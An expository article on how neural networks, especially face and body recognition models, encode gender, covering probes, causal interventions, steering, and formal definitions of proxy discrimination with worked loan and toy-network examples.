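# Intervening on concepts such as gender inside neural networks

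## Why gender is not an input to a face recognition network

Intervening on a concept in a neural network means setting a property that people can name, such as gender or long hair, to a chosen value and measuring how the output changes. (A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, using weights adjusted during training.) Researchers intervene on concepts to explain a network's outputs, and often to find out whether those outputs depend on a protected attribute, which is a property such as gender or race whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics.

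Intervening on a property is easier when it is one of the model's inputs. In a loan model, gender is often a column in a table, so an auditor can change that entry, leave income and savings as they were, and run the model again. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates such pairs of inputs automatically and counts how often the decision changes. Changing the gender entry flipped 2.41% of predictions for a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) that predicted good or bad credit from German records. It flipped 11.27% for a decision tree that predicted income, even though the tree's designers had tried to keep gender from affecting its predictions. The tree still gave men and women the favourable prediction at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.52%, because flips in one direction cancelled flips in the other. Even an input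 column does not always isolate gender. The German data merge it with marital status, so the credit test changed some of both.

A face recognition network receives only a photograph, typically a crop of 112 × 112 pixels around the face, which makes 12,544 pixels with a few colour values each. No pixel or patch of pixels is a gender variable. Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993), in *What's the difference between men and women?*, looked for measurements that separate male from female faces, using photographs of 91 men and 88 women. People told the sexes apart with 96% accuracy even when a swimming cap hid the hair. Twelve simple distances in the full-face picture reached 85%, and reaching 94% took a combination of 16 measurements from the flat picture and from three-dimensional shape.

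The cues also work together. In experiments by Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993), in *Sex discrimination*, people were considerably worse at telling men from women when they saw laser-scanned heads, which lack eyebrows and skin texture. Turning photographs upside down also hurt their performance, which suggests that they weren't relying on one local feature. *Caring or daring?*, a study of first impressions, casts more doubt on whether the face alone is enough. It describes hairstyle as the best single cue and notes that people tend to mistake women for men when hairstyle, jewellery and clothing are missing. The people in these studies report perceived gender, while face datasets record labelled gender, usually as male or female. Neither has to match a person's own identity.

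### From pixels to an embedding

The network isn't trained to predict gender either. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used way of training such networks. Its main training set holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people, and each image is labelled only with whose face it shows. The network turns each face into a list of 512 numbers. A final layer holds 512 weights for each person in the training set, and training adjusts both the network and these weights so that a photograph's list points in nearly the same direction as the right person's weights. If θ is the angle between a photograph's list and a person's weights, the score is 64 cos(θ + 0.5) for the right person and 64 cos θ for everyone else. The extra 0.5 radians (almost 29 degrees) lowers the right person's score, so training has to pack photographs of the same person more tightly together to compensate.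 During training, the angle to the right person falls from around 90 degrees to around 30.

After training, Deng and colleagues discard the 85,000 lists of weights and keep the part of the network that produces the 512 numbers. Those numbers are the face's embedding, or template. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a system computes both embeddings and checks whether the angle between them is small enough. This works for people who weren't in the training set.

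A face recognition network has many layers between the pixels and the embedding. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Every number computed along the way is a hidden unit, and its value for a given photograph is its activation. In image networks, the early layers detect edges and the deeper ones detect increasingly complex patterns, according to work surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

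Researchers no longer rely on finding a single hidden unit for gender because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one unit often takes high values for several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers instead look for a direction, a weighted combination of hidden units along which a concept varies. If the activations are $h_1, \dots, h_d$ and the weights are $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the position of a face along the direction is $v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$. A common way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations over faces labelled male from the average over faces labelled female.

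The best-known example comes from language networks, which also represent each word as a list of numbers. In some of them, the list for "king" minus the list for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction separated male from female. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. They also list concepts that networks store in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. They conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

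To find out whether a layer carries a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. A linear probe also yields a direction for the concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes this direction as the arrow perpendicular to a flat boundary fitted between the activations of examples that have the concept and those of examples that lack it.

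A probe can only find the concept its trainer had in mind. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% in the middle of the network. Similarly, a probe trained on gender labels might miss what a face network encodes.

Probes can predict gender from face embeddings. But the probe is trained separately from the network, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses, so its accuracy is evidence of a correlation but doesn't show whether the network's output depends on gender. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening.

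### Observing and intervening

Observing a variable means noting its value, while intervening means setting that value from outside. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) illustrates the difference with a floor that gets wet from rain or from a neighbour's sprinkler, which the neighbour runs only outside the rainy season. Seeing the sprinkler off is evidence that it is the rainy season, which makes rain, and with it a wet floor, more likely. If someone turns the sprinkler off, that removes one source of water but gives them no evidence about the season. The notation $do(\text{sprinkler} = \text{off})$ marks the intervention, so $P(\text{wet} \mid \text{sprinkler} = \text{off})$ and $P(\text{wet} \mid do(\text{sprinkler} = \text{off}))$ can differ.

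A structural causal model makes this exact. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its causes and some independent noise $e$:

$$\text{season} = f_1(e_1), \quad \text{rain} = f_2(\text{season}, e_2)$$

$$\text{sprinkler} = f_3(\text{season}, e_3), \quad \text{wet} = f_4(\text{rain}, \text{sprinkler}, e_4)$$

An intervention on the sprinkler replaces its equation with "sprinkler = off" and leaves the other three equations unchanged. The season then no longer affects the sprinkler, though it still affects the rain.

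Two variables are confounded when they are correlated for some reason other than the effect of one on the other. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a set of photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on cars. The classifier's bicycle score will be higher, on average, for photographs with cars in them, but editing the cars out will barely change it. Hair length and gender are correlated in face photographs in much the same way, though people disagree about whether hair length merely accompanies gender or is part of how gender shows.

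That disagreement needs one more distinction. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the case of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy itself makes thrombosis more likely. The total effect of the pill is the whole change in thrombosis that follows from taking it. The direct effect is the part that bypasses pregnancy, and the indirect effect, which here lowers the risk, is the part that runs through it. Write $x$ for taking the pill and $x^*$ for not taking it, $Y_x$ for the thrombosis outcome under $do(X = x)$, $Z_x$ for whether pregnancy occurs under the same intervention, and $E$ for an average over women. Then:

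- total effect: $E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$
- direct effect: $E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$
- indirect effect: $E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$

For the direct effect, each woman takes the pill, but her pregnancy status stays what it would have been without it. For the indirect effect, she does not take the pill, but her pregnancy status is what it would have been with it.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which helps him only if he also takes aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug's total effect is recovery, but its direct and indirect effects are both zero.

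The choice between these quantities can matter in court. Pearl cites a US ruling on employment discrimination under which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. This is a direct effect, so it excludes any influence sex has on hiring through an applicant's qualifications.

### Three places to intervene

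Goyal and colleagues model concepts such as the objects in the scene, the lighting and the camera as causes of the image, which in turn causes the classifier's output. In symbols, the image is $I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, e)$ and the output is $f(I)$. Anyone who has the network knows $f$ exactly, but nobody knows $g$ in full because it covers everything from the person's life to the camera's electronics. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same causal chain and also keeps the vocabulary of concepts separate from the pixels. Since the hidden layers are inside $f$, a researcher can intervene at three points: the concepts, the image and the hidden layers.

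One possible target of an intervention is the person or scene. For a classifier that labels people as doctors, Goyal and colleagues' ideal experiment would replace every male doctor in a picture with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. For a portrait, this is mostly a thought experiment, and it is underspecified because it doesn't settle whether the sitter would have had the same haircut if she had been a man. Changing the person's gender also changes everything that follows from it, including habits of hair and makeup, unless the researcher holds some of those fixed.

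A researcher can more easily change the image, either by editing the pixels by hand or by using a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures. The change in the face recognition network's output then reflects everything the edit changed. If the generative model lengthens the hair while making a face look more feminine, the measurement includes the effect of the longer hair.

To intervene on a hidden layer, the researcher leaves the photograph unchanged and changes the layer's activations, for example by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to them. The remaining layers then run as usual. This measures how much the later layers depend on that direction. It misses gender information carried outside that direction, and it counts anything else the direction carries as gender.

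The measured effect of gender can depend a good deal on whether one changes it in the input or in a hidden layer. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) compared the two in language models, where gender can be an explicit word in the input. They turned 1,000 German loan applications into prose and had Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, rate each applicant as a good or bad credit risk. Switching the stated gender between female and male changed the average probability of "bad" by less than 1%. When they instead set the stated gender to "unknown" and steered along a gender direction in a hidden layer, the model's sensitivity was 5%, with men rated the worse risks.

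These percentages measure slightly different quantities. The 5% is a slope, the change in output per unit of a steering coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, whereas the figure under 1% is the difference between two groups. The two interventions also changed different things, which is a more interesting reason for the gap. Cyberey and colleagues extracted their direction from sentences that reflect gender stereotypes, and they wanted it to pick up associated traits and occupations as well as gendered words. Whether a stereotyped occupation is part of gender is the same kind of question as whether a haircut is.

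### A toy network

Two hidden units are enough to reproduce the difficulty. Suppose a network computes the following from a photograph:

- $s$, which is 1 for a female-typical face shape and 0 otherwise. In this population it always matches labelled gender.
- $l$, which is 1 for long hair and 0 otherwise. Of the women, 80% have long hair; of the men, 20% do.

The output is

$$y = 0.5s + 0.5l.$$

Both units in this network have a clear meaning, the weights are known, and there is no noise. But gender is not an input and does not appear in the formula, so we cannot read the effect of gender on $y$ from the formula alone.

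## How face recognition networks encode gender

The toy network is built so that the unit $s$ matches labelled gender exactly. Real face recognition networks are not built with such a unit, but a simple classifier can still predict gender from their embeddings with more than 90% accuracy.

### Why training on identity leaves gender in the embedding

Face recognition networks are trained to place photographs of the same person close together in the embedding. A network scores worse if it encodes a smile or a turned head, because these can differ between two photographs of one person. Labelled gender is the same in every photograph of a person, so encoding it does not push those photographs apart, and it helps separate each person from about half of everyone else.

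This makes it easy for the network to keep information about gender, but doesn't force it to. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues point out in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) that the training score doesn't favour any particular arrangement of people, so a random scatter would do equally well as long as different people ended up far enough apart. Yet when they plotted the embeddings of celebrity photographs from ArcFace and from FaceNet, an older network, men and women fell into clearly separate regions. They attribute this to some combination of starting weights, training procedure, architecture and data.

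They also measured which attributes shape the embedding most, using photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA, a collection with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". For each label, they compared the distances between faces that share its value with the distances between faces that differ in it, using at most one photograph per person on each side. A larger difference between the two sets of distances means that the attribute shapes the embedding more. They also calculated how much each label varies across photographs of the same person. In all five networks, the labels that varied least within a person tended to shape the embedding most, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66. The argument about efficiency predicts this result, although stable attributes such as gender and baldness may also be easier to see.

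Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, followed the process during training. They estimated the mutual information between the embedding and an attribute, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their method trains a second network, $T$, to give high scores to real pairs of an embedding $f$ and an attribute value $a$, and low scores to pairs with the attribute values shuffled. The scores give a lower bound:

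$$I(F;A) \ge E_{\text{real}}[T(f,a)] - \log E_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{T(f,a)}]$$

Gender information in the final layer peaked early, within the first 25,000 training steps in one network and 40,000 in another, and then declined slightly. Information about head angle peaked early too but fell much faster, from 1.13 to 0.59 in one of the networks, while information about identity generally rose. So the networks picked up both attributes at the start and later shed much more of the one that varies within a person. (Dhar and colleagues took gender from another network's estimates, so strictly they measured agreement with that network.)

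### Deleting units at random

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) examined how information about gender is distributed across the embedding's 512 numbers. They studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They ran 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people through it (their methods section says 22,248) and collected the 512 activations for each photograph.

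They then repeated three tasks (recognising people, predicting labelled gender and estimating head angle) using only random subsets of the units. The subsets contained 256 units, 128, 64 and so on down to 2, with 50 subsets of each size. If a task relied on a few special units, performance would depend heavily on whether a subset included them.

Recognition remained accurate with far fewer units. Parde and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that two photographs of the same person have more similar embeddings than two photographs of different people, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 and 0.72 with 2, and it depended little on which units they sampled.

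To classify gender, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combination of units that best separates two labelled groups. They fitted it on 3,231 people and tested it on the other 300, then repeated this with different test groups until they had tested everyone. With all 512 units, it classified 91.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 57% for always answering "male". Gender accuracy fell steadily as they removed units. Estimates of head angle failed much sooner and were no better than chance with 32 units.

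Parde and colleagues also used analysis of variance to calculate how much of each unit's variation is associated with identity, gender or head angle.

| | Identity | Gender | Head angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a statistically significant difference | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Mean share of a unit's variance | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Largest share in any unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The 71.5% is the least informative number in the table because, with over 22,000 photographs, a unit passes the test if gender explains as little as 0.07% of its variance. The test also treats photographs of the same person as independent, which makes it easier to pass.

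The gap between 69.1% for identity and 0.45% for gender should be read with care, for two reasons. Each person has one gender label, so the variance that goes with gender is part of the variance that goes with identity. Also, sorting 22,357 photographs into 3,531 groups would appear to explain about 16% of the variance even in a unit unrelated to identity. Neither comes close to explaining the whole gap. A typical unit varies a great deal from person to person, and hardly any of that variation follows gender.

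How can units this weak add up to 91.1%? A rough calculation shows that they can. If gender explains a share $r^2$ of a unit's variance and the two groups are equally large, the group averages differ by

$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}}$$

standard deviations. For $r^2 = 0.0045$ this is 0.13, so the male and female distributions overlap almost completely. But if $n$ such units vary independently within each group and follow the normal distribution, the best weighted combination of them classifies a fraction

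$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

of faces correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 53% for one unit, 61% for 16 and 94% for all 512. The last figure is close to what Parde and colleagues measured. Independence is only an approximation, though a fair one: 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size.

This is a distributed code, in which many units each carry a little of the information. In a sparse code, a few highly informative units carry it. The network's code for identity has features of both, since every unit is informative about identity and different units are informative in different ways.

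### Directions and single units

Even if no single unit represents gender, a direction in the embedding space might. Parde and colleagues looked for such a direction with principal component analysis, which replaces the 512 units with 512 new axes. The first axis is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Each later axis is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

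Different attributes mostly lined up with different axes. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 components. The direction that best separates male from female faces lined up mainly with components 150 to 200, though gender also had an effect in components 2 to 10. The direction for head angle lined up mainly with components after 200. To check that this pattern mattered for prediction, Parde and colleagues predicted each attribute from 30 neighbouring components at a time. Gender prediction worked best where the gender effects were largest.

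They then compared the original units with the new axes. Each of the 512 units aligned weakly with every component, so it mixed identity, gender and head angle. They concluded that meaning lies in directions and that there is no reason to expect a single unit to be meaningful.

The toy network can show why the choice of units is arbitrary. Replace $s$ and $l$ with two new units,

$$u_1 = s + l, \qquad u_2 = s - l,$$

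and compute the output as $y = 0.5u_1$. The output is the same as before for every photograph. With equal numbers of men and women, however, the best guess from $u_1$ alone is right 90% of the time, and the best guess from $u_2$ alone 60% of the time. Together they still determine gender exactly, because $(u_1 + u_2)/2 = s$. What used to be one unit is now a direction across two. Similarly, a face recognition system compares embeddings by the angle between them, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves every angle unchanged. Training therefore has no reason to line gender up with one of the 512 units.

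Results for ArcFace are consistent with this. In *ArcFace Knows the Gender, Too!*, Farzaneh (2021) trained several standard classifiers to predict gender from ArcFace's 512 output units. Linear discriminant analysis, which combines all the units at once, was 94.8% accurate on about 11,600 test faces. Decision trees, which use one unit at a time, reached 68.2% with up to four splits and only 74.0% with up to 100.

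Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, searched the hidden layers of a 50-layer face recognition network for the units most useful for predicting each CelebA label. The best single unit for gender was 96.2% accurate on test photographs, compared with 97.7% for the best entire layer and 98.2% for a network they trained specifically to predict the labels. By the same rough arithmetic as above, the best single unit in Parde and colleagues' embedding would be only about 58% accurate.

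Parde and colleagues examined only the embedding, while Diniz and Schwartz could choose from every convolutional layer, some with more than 800,000 activations. Diniz and Schwartz found that, in the middle of the network, the eight best units in a layer did about as well as the full layer for most labels, but they did much worse in the first and last layers. One likely reason is that the middle layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Rotating the units there would change what the network computes, so individual units can matter in a way that they don't in the embedding. Describing gender as a direction therefore fits the embedding better than it fits the network as a whole.

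### What else an embedding holds

Other face networks give similar or higher figures for gender. In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) measured how much information about gender and ethnicity face embeddings contained before trying to remove it. They trained classifiers on 9,000 photographs and tested them on 1,800 photographs of other people, with equal numbers from six groups defined by gender and three broad categories of ethnic origin. A neural network predicted gender with 97.7% accuracy. Classifiers retrained on only 10% of the embedding's features still predicted both attributes accurately. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, made without using the labels, the faces formed six clusters that largely matched the six groups.

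Deleting the units that look most gendered may not protect people's privacy, because the remaining units may be enough to recover the gender label.

Face recognition embeddings also encode many attributes besides gender. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained one large classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings, 40 from the CelebA dataset and 73 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They counted an attribute as easily predictable if accuracy, averaged over faces with and without it, exceeded 90%. They counted any other attribute as predictable if accuracy exceeded 90% on the half of the faces where the classifier was most confident. They found 39 attributes easily predictable and another 35 predictable. On CelebA, the classifier predicted gender with 98.9% accuracy from FaceNet embeddings and 98.4% from ArcFace embeddings.

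They were surprised that the attributes that were easy to predict included many that a person can easily change, such as hairstyle, glasses, hats and lipstick, while the shape of the nose and face was harder to predict. This seems to conflict with the idea that training removes whatever varies between images of the same person. Diniz and Schwartz, who also found hats and glasses easy to predict, suggest that people have favourite accessories, so an accessory can help identify someone. For example, glasses make a celebrity who always wears them in public easier to recognise.

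Correlated labels are another part of the explanation. Terhörst and colleagues found that most men in CelebA wear no lipstick, earrings or makeup, and that most have some beard. A classifier that detected only gender would therefore predict lipstick quite well. Conversely, a probe trained to predict gender may owe some of its accuracy to makeup and beards. Its direction would then mix these with face shape, and high accuracy would not rule this out.

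### Networks that recognise bodies

Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) extended these questions to networks that identify people from images of the whole body, often taken at a distance and in different clothes. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, they trained four such networks on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. For each network, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of half the people in three test collections could predict the gender of the other half. Linear classifiers could also predict the camera angle and even which collection an image came from.

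Metz and colleagues noticed that the networks that were better at identifying people also seemed to keep more information about gender and camera angle. They call this paradoxical, since one might expect a better recogniser to discard more of the information unrelated to identity. The result is easier to explain for gender, which helps to tell people apart, than for camera angle. But they compared only four networks, and the two strongest use a transformer architecture while the two weakest use an older convolutional one. The architecture could account for both the better recognition and the extra information.

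*AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the mutual-information method of Dhar and colleagues to three body recognition networks, all transformers. SemReID, the best at identification, put the right person first in 34.8% of searches and kept the least gender information. PFD, a close second at 32.9%, generally kept the most information about the measured attributes. The weakest network, at 28.0%, fell between them. Gender information therefore didn't rise or fall steadily with accuracy, and the two studies together don't establish whether better recognition goes with more gender information or less.

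Body mass index scored well above gender in all three networks, but part of this gap may come from the measure, mutual information. An attribute with two equally common values can reach at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however clearly the network encodes it. A continuous attribute such as body mass index has no such ceiling, and it exceeded 1.2 in PFD. Pal and colleagues advise caution in comparing attributes for this reason. SemReID's value for gender settled at around 0.13, roughly a fifth of the 0.69 maximum.

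### What the accuracy of a probe can show

When a probe accurately predicts the gender of people it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information that correlates with labelled gender. How much it contains is less certain, because accuracy depends on the probe. Farzaneh used different probes on the same ArcFace embeddings and got accuracies from 54.5% to 96.4%. The lowest came from a method that used the 100 nearest faces by straight-line distance and labelled nearly everyone female. Someone who tried only that method might have concluded that ArcFace hardly encodes gender.

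A classifier's low score for gender doesn't show that the embeddings lack that information. Terhörst and colleagues list three possible reasons for a low score: the pattern may not exist, it may be too complex for the classifier, or there may be too few suitable examples to learn it from. In their tests, gender accuracy for ArcFace was 98.4% on CelebA but 83.9% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where they had far fewer training photographs. FaceNet's accuracy hardly changed. They attribute ArcFace's weaker results on Labeled Faces in the Wild to the shortage of training data and the more complex patterns in its embeddings.

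There is also a sense in which no layer adds any gender information. Each layer depends only on the layer before it, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality,

$$I(\text{gender}; \text{photograph}) \ge I(\text{gender}; \text{layer}).$$

The pixels contain at least as much information about gender as any activations the network computes from them. Dhar and colleagues' estimates nevertheless rise in some layers and fall in others because, they say, their measure tracks how predictable an attribute is from a layer. When researchers say that a layer "encodes" gender, they usually mean that a fairly simple classifier can extract it.

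These findings don't establish that the network uses gender, though some of the researchers assume it does. Dhar and colleagues rank the relevance of age, gender and head angle to recognition by how much information about each remains in the final layer. Diniz and Schwartz similarly infer that glasses and hats are relevant to recognition because the network encodes them. Yet Parde and colleagues could estimate head angle to within 7.35 degrees from an embedding meant to match people regardless of head angle. Replacing probe accuracy with mutual information doesn't help, because it too measures only a statistical relationship between the activations and the attribute.

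For an embedding, there is one qualification. If two embeddings $a$ and $b$ both have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\theta = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_{512}b_{512},$$

and the same formula holds after rotating the axes so that one of them is the gender direction. Gender therefore enters every comparison, but perhaps only by a tiny amount. Suppose that women sit at 0.01 along this direction and men at −0.01, with almost no overlap. A probe would then be nearly perfect, although this direction raises or lowers the cosine by only 0.0001. A probe's accuracy depends on how well the groups separate relative to their spread, whereas their effect on the comparison depends on the actual distances.

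In earlier layers, the effect may be exactly zero. If the toy network kept its original units but its output changed from $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$ to $y = l$, it would still compute $s$, and a probe on the hidden units would still predict gender with 100% accuracy, but the output would ignore $s$. Looking at the output wouldn't reveal this either, since it would still average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men because of their hair.

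## When an encoded attribute is also used

A network can encode gender without using it, for example by computing a unit for gender that has no effect on its output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a program has proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of an intermediate computation is strongly associated with the attribute and changing that result can change the program's output. A probe tests for the association but not for the effect on the output.

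An auditor needs to see inside the program to apply this definition. Datta and colleagues explain why with four rules a bank might use to decide who gets a home loan.

### Four loan rules

Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from each of four zip codes (US postcodes). Everyone in w1 and w2 is white, and everyone in b1 and b2 is black. In each zip code, half of the applicants have expressed high interest in a loan and half low interest. Datta and colleagues' zip codes are only predominantly white or black, but making each one entirely white or black simplifies the arithmetic.

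| Rule | Who gets an offer | White applicants with an offer | Black applicants with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred use | Residents of w1 and w2 | 100% | 0% |
| No use | Residents of w1 and b1 | 50% | 50% |
| Masked use | High-interest residents of w1 and w2, low-interest residents of b1 and b2 | 50% | 50% |

An auditor can detect explicit use by changing the race entry and running the program again. Inferred use leaves no race entry to change, but the gap in offers reveals it. The no-use rule might simply favour suburbs, if w1 and b1 are suburban. Under masked use, the bank wants to lend to white people without leaving a gap in its records, so the black applicants it chooses for offers are ones who will probably decline.

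Comparing offers by race gives the same figures for no use and masked use, but the two rules differ internally. The masked rule has to check whether the zip code is w1 or w2. The answer matches race exactly, and reversing it reverses the decision for every applicant. The no-use rule only checks whether the zip code is w1 or b1, which is unrelated to race.

An auditor who also had the interest column could catch the masked rule from outside, because among applicants with high interest, every white applicant gets an offer and no black applicant does. But she would have to know to split the data by interest, and a more complicated program could hide the same check behind a combination of variables that nobody thinks to try.

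### Why association must run both ways

To state the definition exactly, split the program into two parts. The first part, $p_1$, computes an intermediate value $U$ from the inputs $X$. The second part, $p_2$, computes the output from $X$ and $U$. Then $U$ is influential if, for some inputs $x$, there are two values $u$ and $u'$ with

$$p_2(x, u) \neq p_2(x, u').$$

This is an intervention on $U$, since the other inputs keep their values. $U$ is a perfect proxy for the protected attribute $Z$ if each can be computed from the other, meaning that there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that $Z = f(U)$ and $U = g(Z)$ for everyone in the population.

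It is less obvious why $Z$ must reveal $U$. Without that condition, the entire zip code would be a proxy for race, because each zip code reveals the applicant's race. The no-use rule depends on the zip code, so it would count as using race. The condition prevents this, because knowing that someone is white doesn't tell you whether they live in w1 or w2.

Datta and colleagues add that, given enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected attribute from all of them together. One-way association would therefore rule out most machine-learned models. It would rule out every face recognition model, because a photograph of a face usually reveals gender and every output depends on the photograph.

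Tschantz (2022) raises an objection in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* using the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals its user's sex, but sex doesn't reveal the locker number, so the number is not a two-way proxy. This seems odd, since the point of a proxy is to predict its target. Datta and colleagues replied that a program can compute a proxy from the locker number by working out which room the locker is in. That answer works as long as the program computes the room as a separate step.

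### Degrees of association and influence

Perfect proxies are rare, and an influence that shows up for one improbable input hardly matters. Datta and colleagues therefore measure both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. For association they use

$$d(U,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U,Z)},$$

where $H(U \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $U$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(U,Z)$ is the total uncertainty about both. This equals the mutual information between $U$ and $Z$ divided by $H(U,Z)$. For influence they draw two people at random, with inputs $X$ and $X'$, and give the first person the second person's intermediate value:

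$$\iota = \Pr\big[\,p_2(X, p_1(X)) \neq p_2(X, p_1(X'))\,\big].$$

A program has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-proxy use if some intermediate computation has an association of at least $\varepsilon$ and an influence of at least $\delta$. In the masked loan rule, the check for w1 or w2 has association 1. Its influence is 0.5, because half the time the second person has the same value as the first.

The entire zip code has association 0.5, so if $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 or less, the no-use rule would count as proxy use. The problem shrinks as inputs become more detailed. With 1,024 equally common zip codes, half entirely white and half entirely black, the association would be only 0.1.

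In the toy network $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$, with equal numbers of men and women, the face-shape unit $s$ has association 1 with gender and influence 0.5. If the output is $y = l$ instead, $s$ has no influence. The only unit with influence is then hair length $l$, which has association 0.16 and influence 0.5, so whether this second network uses gender depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is above or below 0.16.

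Real associations can be much smaller. Datta and colleagues examined the promotion rule behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about exams for firefighters in New Haven. The whole rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its separate parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Every candidate who passed the lieutenant exam was non-minority, but failing it was much less informative about race. The differences are small and the data cover only 118 people, so the example illustrates the definition more than it tests it.

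A clearer example comes from Adult, a widely used set of US census records. Datta and colleagues removed the gender column and trained a decision tree to predict who earns more than $50,000. The tree's first split was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands in these data are male.

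Deleting such a column may not be enough. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), treated marital status as the protected attribute and removed relationship status from the data. The retrained tree contained a new proxy built from age, sex and capital losses, with association and influence both around 0.1.

### The impossibility theorem

Could one define proxy use without looking inside the program, from the function it computes and the population it runs on? Datta and colleagues list four properties that such a definition should have:

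- **Explicit use.** If $Z$ is itself an influential input, the model has proxy use of $Z$.
- **Preprocessing.** If a model has proxy use of $Z$, it still has it after someone replaces one input with a function of the other inputs that always gives the same value.
- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence.** If the inputs are independent of $Z$, the model has no proxy use of $Z$.

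No definition based only on the function and the population can have all four properties, though each sounds reasonable. Without the preprocessing property, for example, a bank could fall outside the definition by replacing race with a perfect predictor of race.

Datta and colleagues prove this with three binary variables. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let $Y = X \oplus Z$, which is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these variables determine the third, but each pair is independent.

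1. The model $Y \oplus Z$ has $Z$ as an influential input, so by explicit use it has proxy use of $Z$.
2. Add $X$ as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy property, nothing changes.
3. Replace $Y$ with $X \oplus Z$, which always has the same value. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use. It now computes $(X \oplus Z) \oplus Z$.
4. The two $Z$s cancel, so this function equals $X$ and ignores $Z$. By the dummy property we can drop $Z$, and the model that simply outputs $X$ has proxy use of $Z$.
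5. But $X$ is independent of $Z$, so by independence this model has no proxy use. That is a contradiction.

The proof works because $(X \oplus Z) \oplus Z$ cancels to $X$. The two are the same function, so a definition that considers only functions has to treat them alike. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying their definition to the program as written. Changing only one occurrence of $Z$ in $(X \oplus Z) \oplus Z$ changes the output, so $Z$ is not a dummy and the fourth step fails. The drawback is that two programs with the same output for every possible input can get different verdicts.

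Another option is to reject one of the properties, plausibly explicit use. If $X$ is ability and $Y$ is a test score that gender has distorted, the model $Y \oplus Z$ uses gender to undo the distortion, and its output is unrelated to gender. Many people would not call that discrimination.

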